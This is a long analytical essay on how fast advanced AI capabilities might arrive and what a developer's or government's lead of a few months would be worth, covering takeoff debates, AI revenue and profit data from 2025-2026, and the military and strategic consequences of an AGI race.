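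The chimpanzee case is weaker than its prominence in the debate suggests. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* is a critique of Christiano's answer to it, yet its author moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff as a result. Christiano thought that anyone who already found it plausible that untargeted abilities can jump should not be surprised by humans, and so should learn little from them about intelligence in particular. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He thought Christiano had shown only that AI progress might go differently, and had then gone back to assuming that it would be smooth.

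### Why the atomic bomb was a jump

Christiano conceded that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to his account of technology. Grace (2015) reports in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times. The first nuclear bombs represented about 7,000 years of improvement in energy per kilogram at the earlier rate of progress, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*.

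Nuclear explosives were so much more powerful than older ones because they drew on the forces inside atomic nuclei instead of on chemical bonds, and nothing in nature lies between those two scales of energy. Grace argues that critical mass, the amount of uranium or plutonium below which a chain reaction dies out, explains why a single bomb goes off suddenly, but not why the technology improved so suddenly. Older explosives relied on chain reactions too. Scientists discovered fission only in 1938. Even if bombs had grown steadily more powerful from then until 1945, each year would have brought roughly 1,000 years of normal progress.

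In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano adds that making a nuclear bomb weaker or less reliable doesn't make it cheaper. Spending half as much on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, would not have produced a slightly worse bomb six months earlier. AI has so far been different, because a training run half the size produces a working system that is somewhat less capable. Grace saw no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. There could still be one if some way of learning is vastly more powerful than current methods and has no intermediate version.

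Whether the bomb was a jump also depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,400, while the same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including the development programme. Christiano estimated that bombs took about four years to build and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives on cost. A reader of his post objected that cost per ton was the wrong measure, because one aircraft could now do what had taken a whole bombing campaign.

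Nuclear power, by contrast, does not seem to Christiano to have been a major jump. It used the same physics, but electricity customers care about price, and it was not enormously cheaper than other sources. If AI follows the nuclear example, a single breakthrough could transform warfare while the economy changes gradually.

### A test based on revenue

Evolution and atomic physics are distant comparisons, and Christiano wanted evidence from AI itself. In a 2023 exchange with AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, he proposed using the revenue of general AI systems. On the slow view, these systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they earn less, but nobody says how much less. Christiano suggested spreading the fast view's probability evenly on a log scale from $10 million ("ten people in a basement") to $10 trillion, so that a fast takeoff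 is equally likely to begin during each of the six tenfold increases.

On the slow view, we would expect revenue to pass every level in this range. Reaching each level is less likely on the fast view, so each one reached is evidence for the slow view.

| Revenue reached | Chance of getting this far on the fast view | Total factor in favour of the slow view |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2/3 | 1.5 |
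| $100 billion | 1/3 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 1/6 | 6 |

In August 2026 Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) above $65 billion, and the Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion, so these two firms together have passed $100 billion. Someone who gave the two views even odds before AI earned anything should now give the fast view 25%. Someone who chose even odds in 2023, when revenue was already around $1 billion, should count only the two tenfold increases since then, which favour the slow view by a factor of 2 and leave the fast view at 33%. Christiano was also willing to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion, which lowers the factor favouring the slow view at $100 billion from 3 to about 2.3.

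Revenue has grown faster than Christiano expected. In 2023 he thought it was on track for $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner, and it reached about ten times that. Fast growth shortens the time between one level and the next, even though it isn't a jump.

Byrnes objected that the fast view does not imply any such forecast. He believed that current language models were not early versions of AGI, so he could not use his expectation of a fast takeoff to predict how much they would earn. Similarly, the law of conservation of energy cannot be used to predict how quickly a radioactive substance decays, and nobody considers this a flaw in the law. He also thought that the first billion dollars had always been very likely, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year and tourists had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s.

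Christiano replied that a fast takeoff does imply that current AI won't transform the world before AGI arrives. He said that if language models earned tens of trillions of dollars, takeoff would be slow, whatever people called them. Byrnes expected them to level off at roughly the importance of the internet or the car. Christiano asked exactly what level that was, and why $1 trillion should be possible but not $10 trillion.

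Each has a point. The early steps are weak evidence, since almost everybody expected AI to earn something. Starting the range at $1 billion reduces the present factor from 3 to 2, and starting it at $100 billion removes the evidence altogether. But this test can't prove a believer in fast takeoff wrong if they never name a ceiling, and Byrnes's comparison with the internet at least suggests one. The test will be much more informative if revenue passes $1 trillion.

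The wider economy gives less support to the slow view. AI revenue of $100 billion is about a thousandth of world output, which is still growing at its usual rate. If AI able to take over the world arrived in 2028, world output would not have time to double over a complete four-year period first. Takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's definition, however smoothly revenue had risen. At the pace of the past three years, about 4.6-fold a year, AI revenue would take another three years to reach $10 trillion. The early-training argument doesn't require such a large economic effect, because a system can earn back its training cost without visibly affecting world output.

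### A steady index and sudden scores

The steadiest evidence comes from Epoch AI's capability index, on which a straight line fitted to earlier records came within a point of GPT-6 Astra's score. Particular abilities have moved much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules a system has to work out for itself, and humans can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5% at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September. (Astra also scored 99.9% with added features designed by OpenAI, but that figure isn't comparable with the others.)

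For a customer who needed only this ability in September, the best system from six months earlier would have been almost useless, since it scored less than 1% as high as the newer one. This is very close to what Yudkowsky described, and it happened while the general index rose at its normal pace.

The two results are consistent because scores on a single test often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again near the top. An index that combines many tests whose scores rise fastest at different times can rise almost in a straight line. The puzzles also exaggerate how common jumps are, since people who design a new test choose tasks that current systems fail. This jump also happened in more than one step. The July score lies about halfway between the other two, so somebody did have a slightly weaker version, though only for about six weeks.

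The same issue came up in the earlier debate. The writer Gwern, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that language models had improved smoothly at predicting text, but that no one could tell in advance from the scores alone that a model scoring 0.80 would be useful when one scoring 0.90 was largely useless (lower is better). Yudkowsky called it a "shell game" to cite smooth trends on such measures and then promise smooth changes in what AI can do. Christiano answered that he was equally happy to predict jobs and dollars, and asked Yudkowsky to propose others if those were the wrong measures.

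Dollars are the right measure for a firm selling a general system. Its customers want thousands of different things, so its income should behave more like the index than like the score on one test. The exception would be a single ability that affects all the others, and AI research is the obvious candidate.

Independent evidence suggests that AI systems can't yet keep research going by themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, agents that can carry out a human's idea but can't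 produce acceptable findings of their own probably have a multiplication factor well below 1.

This is also the ability that Byrnes expected to make the difference. He thought that language models could invent a new concept or correct a mistaken belief now and then, but would go badly wrong if left to repeat the process indefinitely. A system that could do it reliably would keep learning without further help, much as AlphaGo's successors improved by playing against themselves. He found it plausible that once it was widely known how to build such a system, one far beyond human ability would follow within a couple of years. If he is right, the last system too unreliable to keep learning on its own could look only slightly worse on a research test and still earn its developer a good income as an assistant, but it would lack the ability that makes its successor so powerful.

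## How much profit can an early developer keep, and for how long?

A firm that pays $5 for an AI system to do a job that used to cost $500 gains $495. The developer gains less than $5, because it spends some of that on chips and electricity. If the firm's competitors buy the same system, they will all cut their prices, and most of the $495 will end up with their customers. So a slightly weaker AGI could be very valuable to the world and still earn its developer too little to repay the training run.

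### What innovators have kept in the past

According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the gains from innovation in American businesses outside farming over the whole postwar period. He calls this share Schumpeterian profits, which firms earn because they can keep some of the returns from innovation. Nearly all the rest went to other people, largely through lower prices.

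The 2.2% is an average over the life of an innovation. Innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first, and their share shrinks as others catch up. If the benefit lasts forever and we discount future money at 10% a year, these two figures imply that the innovator's profit shrinks by about a fifth each year.

AI profits would probably shrink faster than that. But on the same assumptions, a developer that kept the entire benefit of its system for six months and nothing afterwards would end up with only about 5% of the total. A short lead gives a developer a small share of the total benefit even when the lead is extremely profitable, so Nordhaus's figure is less damaging to the early-training argument than it first appears.

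The 2.2% figure is also an average over a huge range of innovations, many of which nobody could patent or hide. AI developers can keep their methods secret and charge for every use, and few firms can afford to compete with them. But competitors imitate AI unusually quickly. I doubt anyone can say whether the right figure for AI is higher or lower.

The argument holds even if the developer keeps only a small share of the gains. Suppose the slightly weaker AGI raised world output by 1%, or roughly $1 trillion a year. At an initial share of 7%, its developer would earn $35 billion in six months, more than three times the cost of a $10 billion run.

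Nordhaus's estimate is more worrying for shareholders. NBER describes his example from the dot-com boom, in which productivity growth in the "new economy", 5% of output, jumps from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If the new firms could keep 90% of the gains, their market value should rise by about $6 trillion, close to the actual increase between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 2.2%, and value rises in proportion, the increase should have been about $150 billion. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), a later version of the paper, is named after the mistake of expecting gold to keep its price once an alchemist can make it cheaply.

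### How long does a lead last?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports an analysis by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee. The median model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months, compared with six months in Christiano's example.

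These figures are for individual models, though, and a firm can lead for longer by replacing its own model. OpenAI made most of the record-setting models since September 2024, so it kept the lead through some of the changes. A model also doesn't immediately lose its customers when it falls a point behind on an index.

Profits are in more danger when a competitor offers nearly the same product for much less. The most likely low-priced substitute is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. It also estimates that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. An early developer can therefore expect a rival of similar quality within weeks and a cheap substitute within four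 to seven months.

Prices fall accordingly. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* quotes Epoch's median estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls 50-fold a year. At that rate, the price after six months is about a seventh of what it was. Dubach's example is Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B, which matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests and costs $0.10 instead of $3.00 to read a million tokens (short pieces of text). Matching a few tests is easier than doing a customer's work equally well, so the gap in value for money is probably smaller than the gap in price.

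Customers mostly haven't switched to the cheap versions. If they wanted only a fixed level of performance, those versions would ruin any early developer within months. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of that gap must come from distrust of Chinese suppliers and a shortage of chips in China. Still, it suggests that most of the money goes to systems at or near the frontier, and that a developer has to keep paying for new ones to stay there.

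### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) is the best study of a single model's finances. Outsiders can't see how much each of OpenAI's models earns, so the paper adds up everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, using press reports and OpenAI's statements. The figures were revised in March 2026, after it emerged that serving customers had cost more than first estimated.

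| GPT-5's four months as flagship | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to serve users | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Staff, marketing and administration | $1.7 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

Gross profit from GPT-5 covered about 40% of the development cost. At the same monthly rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to repay it. OpenAI roughly broke even after staff and other running costs, and probably made a loss after paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under an existing agreement. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months.

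The $5 billion is a rough estimate. Sevilla and colleagues started counting in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which leaves out earlier research that GPT-5 relied on. Much of the spending they did count will also help later models. The $6 billion in revenue includes sales that OpenAI's older models would have made anyway, which the break-even condition excludes. Free users also accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's serving costs. Without them, the gross margin would have been above 60% instead of about 30%, though some of them will start paying.

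Anthropic was in a similar position in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that it had a gross margin of about 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion and spent $4.1 billion on training. That gives a gross profit of about $1.8 billion, or 44% of what it spent on training.

### What the leaders earned in 2026

Revenue then grew quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion by 31 October, up $10 billion in a month.

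Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The $81 billion comes from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, while the $65 billion figure for July came from one unnamed source. OpenAI has published no such accounts, so its figures come from company statements and press reports. A run rate also overstates what a fast-growing firm has received. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026).

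Anthropic filed its first accounts on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter figures a week later. American rules require the annual figures in such a filing to be audited, but not the quarterly ones. The table uses quarterly figures from press coverage, with the first quarter calculated by subtraction.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result | Revenue per dollar of compute |
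|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | −$1.7 billion | $1.41 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion | $1.72 |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was less than 70 cents per dollar spent on compute, including both training new models and serving customers. From the following April to September, revenue exceeded total compute spending by $13 billion. Anthropic's gross profit therefore covered all its spending on training compute in those six months, however it divided its chips between training and serving. This is a much better result than GPT-5's a year earlier.

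Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge for notes that investors can convert into shares. The charge grew mainly because the company had become more valuable, so the headlines about its enormous losses are misleading.

One firm's good half-year doesn't show that the whole industry is profitable. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's annualized revenue was just over $20 billion at the start of the year and $40 billion in August, so it may well have spent more on compute than it earned.

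### What limits the profit

Anthropic has had more customers than it could serve. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company described itself in its filing as consistently short of computing power. To serve more customers, it spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term capacity, which was significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for its return to an operating loss.

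A chip shortage helps a leading developer by keeping the price of AI services high, since no rival can serve everyone either. But it also lets chip owners charge more, so part of the developer's profit goes to them. A newcomer that trained a slightly weaker AGI before anyone else would be hurt most by high chip prices, because it would need enough chips to serve millions of customers at once and might have to rent them at the highest rates.

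The safer alternative is to order capacity years ahead, but then the developer must pay for it even if it loses its lead. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, almost all for computing. About $70 billion of this falls due in the 12 months from October 2026. 吕 (2026) adds in *Anthropic更新招股书*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that about $214 billion of the total depends on conditions such as partners raising money and finishing their sites. This means Anthropic can back out of some of its commitments, but not most of them.

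Customers can also be slow to put a system to use. Large companies have bought AI quickly but, with some exceptions, don't yet depend on it for much of their work. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), but that is only about the cost of one office worker. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that only around 250 customers of any kind paid $10 million or more.

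In some industries, a developer needs someone else's approval before it can sell to willing customers. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky expected AGI technology to be able to drive cars, but doubted that this would put the cars on the roads, because officials have to allow it. Approval also causes the delay in his vaccine example. If a licence takes two years, a six-month lead is worth nothing in that market, because a better system will exist long before anyone can sell the first.

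I think Yudkowsky was right about medicine and cars but overstated the point as an objection to early profits. Anthropic reached a run rate of $81 billion largely by selling tools for programmers, who don't need anyone's permission to use them. The need for permission is a more serious objection to Christiano's larger claim that the early system would transform the world, because so much of the economy is in sectors like housing, transport and health care.

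Copying limits profit too. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's model. It pays for those outputs, so the leader earns money by helping a competitor. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation and hasn't disclosed how much revenue it earns from the practice. A developer could stop distillation completely only by refusing to sell the model.

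Large customers may become competitors. Meta is one of Anthropic's biggest customers, and Khaleej Times reports that it wants to rely less on Claude as it improves its own AI. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In a Capgemini survey, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year because AI was costing more than they had budgeted. Customers may not carry out such plans, but we would expect them to make these plans if high prices were not going to last.

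### What extends the profit

Well before any of this revenue existed, researchers at OpenAI described the advantages of going first and of following (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*). A leader can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure hardware, data and talent before they become scarce. A follower can use the leader's research without paying for it, and knows more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. Some of the research the paper cites concludes that followers often do better overall.

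Some evidence suggests that customers are becoming less likely to leave. Between July and September 2026, more than half of Anthropic's customers spending over $100,000 a year used both its platform for building software and at least one of its own applications, up from about 30% in the last quarter of 2025. A customer has more reason to stay if it has both built its own software around Claude and trained its staff on Claude Code.

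Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. This mostly shows that they were using far more AI. It is weak evidence of loyalty, because the same customers could have increased their spending with OpenAI just as much.

The third quarter was a better test of customer loyalty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. If he is right about the cause, relative quality seems to matter a great deal. But even after losing first place, Anthropic added $5.4 billion to its quarterly revenue, and its run rate rose another 14% in October. The same may not be true in a market that has stopped growing.

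Usage data should also help a leader, since it shows where a model fails across millions of real tasks. Evidence of how much it helps is hard to find. Collecting the data can also deter customers, and Mowshowitz lists issues with data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's difficulties with Claude Fable.

A successful developer attracts talented staff, but they want a share of its success. OpenAI gave its employees $6 billion of stock in 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues. It had between 3,000 and 4,000 employees for much of that year, so they received an average of $1.5 million to $2 million each. If only a few hundred people know how to build the best systems, they will get some of the profit from those systems whichever developer they work for.

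The largest reward for being early has so far come from investors. In November 2025 Anthropic had annualized revenue of less than $9 billion and announced plans to spend $50 billion on computing. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of loans connected to those plans. Lenders agreed to much of this in early 2026, before revenue rose sharply, and were lending against systems that Anthropic had yet to build.

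A year later Anthropic sold shares to the public for $81.3 billion, the largest such sale on record, and placed another $26 billion privately. Some of the first amount may have gone to earlier investors, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for them to sell shares too. Even so, the company raised far more in one week than it had earned from customers since it was founded. A developer with a good system can fund the next one without making a profit, if investors take the system as a sign of larger profits later.

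Investors can also change their minds. Before the sale, some had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after seeing financial details. 吕 reports, citing market rumours, that OpenAI had lowered the target for its funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. A developer that relies on its valuation to fund the next training run could run short of money if the market falls halfway through.

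### How close is this to six months of absurd profit?

Anthropic had $28.5 billion in revenue from April to September 2026 and spent nearly all of it on computing, staff and the development of later systems. Its operating profit was about $0.4 billion, or $4.7 billion before deducting stock pay, donations and similar items. This fits the economists' prediction that rivals who race to be early will use up the gain from being early.

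Anthropic's shareholders, by contrast, gained roughly $430 billion in six months. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in late May, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*, and at about $1.5 trillion in November. The gain is the difference minus the $107 billion from the November sales, though the two valuations may not count employees' shares in the same way. It is far more than any training run has cost, and enough to motivate an early developer. But it consists of expected future profits, which may not materialize, just as many of the profits investors expected in 1999 did not.

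Both results are for systems that help people with their work. A developer whose system could replace most cognitive workers would be competing for the money now spent on their wages. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer that captured trillions of dollars this way could recover its development costs even with thin margins and short-lived models.

Chips would still limit how much of that it could earn in six months. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Suppose one developer controls a tenth of that memory, and its agents work around the clock at the speed of a person. They would do the work of between 14 and 72 million people on 40-hour weeks. If customers paid $20,000 a year per worker's worth of labour, the developer would receive between $140 billion and $720 billion in six months. Anthropic's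 computing commitments for the whole next year are about $70 billion, so even the lower figure would leave a very large profit.

Adoption might be easier than it is now. Firms currently have to reorganise their work around systems that can do only parts of a job, but they already know how to hire someone who can do all of it. Permission might be harder to get, because millions of people who had lost their jobs would demand restrictions. A government would also probably put heavy taxes on a company that was collecting a noticeable share of the nation's wages.

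Rivals would push prices down less than they do today, at least for a while. If a second developer with another tenth of the chips produced an equally good system seven weeks later, the two together would still fall far short of the demand for cognitive work, so neither would have to cut its price much to keep its chips in use. Developers with long contracts for computing would keep most of the difference between that price and the cost of computing, while those renting by the month would lose it to their suppliers. However, Epoch AI estimates that the same memory could run billions of agents if they used efficient open models. Once such a model could do the same work, chips would no longer be scarce enough to hold the price up. The best open models are now about four months behind the frontier.

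## What is a lead of a few months worth militarily?

Thin profits would not stop a government from building a slightly weaker AGI to gain a military lead. Yudkowsky and Christiano reproduce a passage in which Christiano claimed that a slightly worse AI would bring "military capabilities (almost) as great" as an incredibly intelligent one would.

How large the military advantages have to be depends on what the owner wants to do. To stop a later project, the owner has to disable a few data centres or credibly threaten to. To take the project over, it needs control of the site and the help of people who can run the system. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would have to overcome every rival's armed forces, including their nuclear weapons. Christiano's case against a surprise takeover requires only that the owner be able to stop a later project, which makes the case easier to defend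 than it sounds.

The major powers can already destroy a data centre with missiles, but fear of retaliation holds them back. A slightly weaker AGI would help only if it made such an attack harder to trace, harder to defend against or safer from retaliation.

### What has to fit into the lead

Suppose the lead is six months. In that time, the AGI's owner has to turn its general ability into a plan, a program or a weapon, get that to forces that know how to use it, and then use it or threaten to. If the first step takes two months and the second takes three, one month remains to issue an ultimatum and get an answer.

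It is awkward to threaten a rival with software. A government that switches off a rival's power station for an hour to prove that it can do so also shows the rival what to repair. Yudkowsky raised the broader problem that people who own a powerful system that can't yet protect them may keep quiet about it, because showing what it can do would attract attention. An owner that can't safely make threats has to attack without warning, so its leaders must be willing to start what the other side may treat as a war.

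The target also gets stronger during the six months. A developer about to finish a stronger AGI will probably have partly trained versions of it weeks earlier, and some of them may be as good as the attacker's system. The developer can use them to strengthen its defences. An attack is therefore most likely to succeed early in the lead, which is also when the attacker has had the least time to prepare.

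### Software and factories

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists military uses that people expect of very advanced AI, including cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, large swarms of drones, new weapons of mass destruction, missile defence and a huge expansion of industry. Cyberattacks suit a short lead best because they need almost no manufacturing. A system that finds a flaw in a rival's software can also write the program that exploits it, and its owner can run thousands of copies of the system at once.

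Damaging a chosen target takes longer than finding a software flaw. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. The attack took years to prepare, and Iran replaced the machines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that few cyberattacks have had very large effects, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. AGI could shorten the preparation a good deal, because scarce experts do much of it. It would help less with getting into a network with no outside connection.

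In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated that the leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A government with the best closed system can expect rivals to match its present abilities in about that time, or sooner if they have good systems of their own. That would leave time for an operation that takes two months to prepare. However, the institute warned against generalising from its estimate, and a system that does well on test tasks may not be able to disable a defended data centre.

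Factory-made weapons are a worse fit for a lead of a few months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known case for a decisive American lead, expects billions of drones. Output would have to double ten times to grow from a million drones a year to a billion, which in six months means doubling every 18 days. If output doubled once a year instead, it would grow by about 40% in six months. Aschenbrenner also imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. At 2,000 interceptors per missile, defending against a rival with 500 missiles would take a million interceptors.

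An attacker may not need such numbers. In June 2025 Ukraine damaged Russian bombers, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, with 117 small drones smuggled into Russia in lorries. The drones were cheap, but President Zelensky said the operation had taken more than 18 months to prepare. An AGI could have planned it faster, but transporting the drones by lorry would have taken just as long.

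Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity affected military power and think states are unlikely to quickly turn advances in AI into dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has progressed too slowly to make them quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that a six-month lead in AI would bring dominance through new weapons. It is a weaker reason to doubt the value of a lead for cyberattacks, or for a government that already has the weapons and lacks only better plans for using them.

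### How far ahead is far enough?

Aschenbrenner, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly. Those months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. He believes the resulting advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons.

He also writes that ordinary militaries would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". The two statements are compatible only if the leader is still well ahead after those years. If a rival closed a six-month lead in six months, the lead would end before the new weapons arrived.

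His argument also helps the owner of a slightly weaker AGI less than it seems to. If six months separate a human-level system from a far superhuman one, then the slightly weaker AGI is the human-level system, and the project it is supposed to threaten will soon have the superhuman one. The weaker system's owner would have to win with the equivalent of a very large and capable staff, using mostly existing weapons.

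Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to the idea that one step in AI can be decisive. They argue that people who want their country to race to AGI seem to assume that a system at some capability level N can dominate everyone with weaker AI, including those at level N − 1. But perhaps a country at level 30 can dominate one at level 15 and not one at level 29. A rival would then be safe as long as it stayed close behind.

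The levels have no units, so whether 15 of them is a lot depends on how quickly developers climb them. Suppose a level is the gap between one record-setting model and the next, which has recently been about seven weeks. Fifteen levels would then take two years, and a six-month lead would be fewer than four levels. If AI research sped up until each level took a week, the same lead would be 26 levels. Aschenbrenner could therefore accept the whole argument about levels and still believe that months are enough, because the two sides disagree more about the speed of progress than about war.

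The argument has a weakness even if progress is faster, because it treats a military contest as one AI system against another, when many of the targets are machines that took years to build. Ballistic missile submarines are safe because nobody can find them. If a level-30 system could find them all, a rival with a level-29 system would understand the problem almost as well but couldn't replace its fleet in six months. A small lead could therefore be decisive against equipment that takes years to replace.

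An attack on a rival's nuclear arsenal would still have to work almost perfectly. If the rival has 500 warheads, an attack that destroys 95% of them leaves 25, and one that destroys 99% leaves five. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States might win a war against China but isn't willing to lose a major city to do so. The difference between the slightly weaker AGI and the stronger one could matter most in destroying those last few warheads.

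Even a much stronger system might fail to disarm a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that superintelligence would struggle to overcome. It also cites an opposing suggestion that people who ask whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This comparison is a reason to doubt confident forecasts in either direction, but it applies less to a slightly weaker AGI, whose abilities would be closer to those of a large team of experts.

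### Attack before the advantage arrives

Katzke and Futerman say superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if military capability leaps ahead suddenly and the new system can defeat nuclear retaliation. If capability improved gradually, other states could keep up by running their own projects, or could see the advantage coming and interfere.

Under these conditions, a slightly weaker AGI is unlikely to be decisive. If the leap is sudden, as it was with nuclear fission, there may be no slightly weaker system worth having. If progress is gradual enough for such a system to exist, its owner's rivals are probably close behind. Christiano's argument can still hold, since stopping one project takes much less than defeating a nuclear power, but the early developer should not expect to rule the world.

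Katzke and Futerman also argue that the race is dangerous. If superintelligence would let its owner ignore nuclear weapons, and other states knew this, China or Russia would see an American project as an existential threat. They might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, hoping that a limited attack, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, would lead to only a limited war.

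They see three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. Its adversaries might not understand what superintelligence means, in which case they aren't racing and the United States doesn't need to either. It might hide its progress, which is difficult when a project uses so much electricity and so many chips. Or its adversaries might think they could win the race themselves, which would require the race to be very close.

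Rivals will keep pace if their spies can steal the work, and may attack if the spies fail. Strict security could also make an attack easier by concentrating the project in one place.

The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which espionage partly succeeds. A country that steals a model every few months stays a few months behind, which might worry its government without making it desperate. Successful espionage is the more likely outcome at present. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where a company at level 5 can stop the most determined operations by a well-resourced state. Reaching level 4 or 5 would probably take more than a few months. A thief would also need chips and skilled staff to use a stolen model, but a government that can't protect its model shouldn't count on six months of military advantage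 from it.

It is unclear whether states would attack a rival that was ahead in AI. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to radically transformative AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war. This is weak evidence, because people who play such a game have to take the technology seriously, and real governments may not. Rendall and colleagues consider this possibility one of the main reasons to doubt that states would fight. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. An attack also might not end the rival's programme.

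They also give reasons to expect the opposite. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take the same risk if it could see a rival's AI improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a conflict could begin for other reasons. Even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis.

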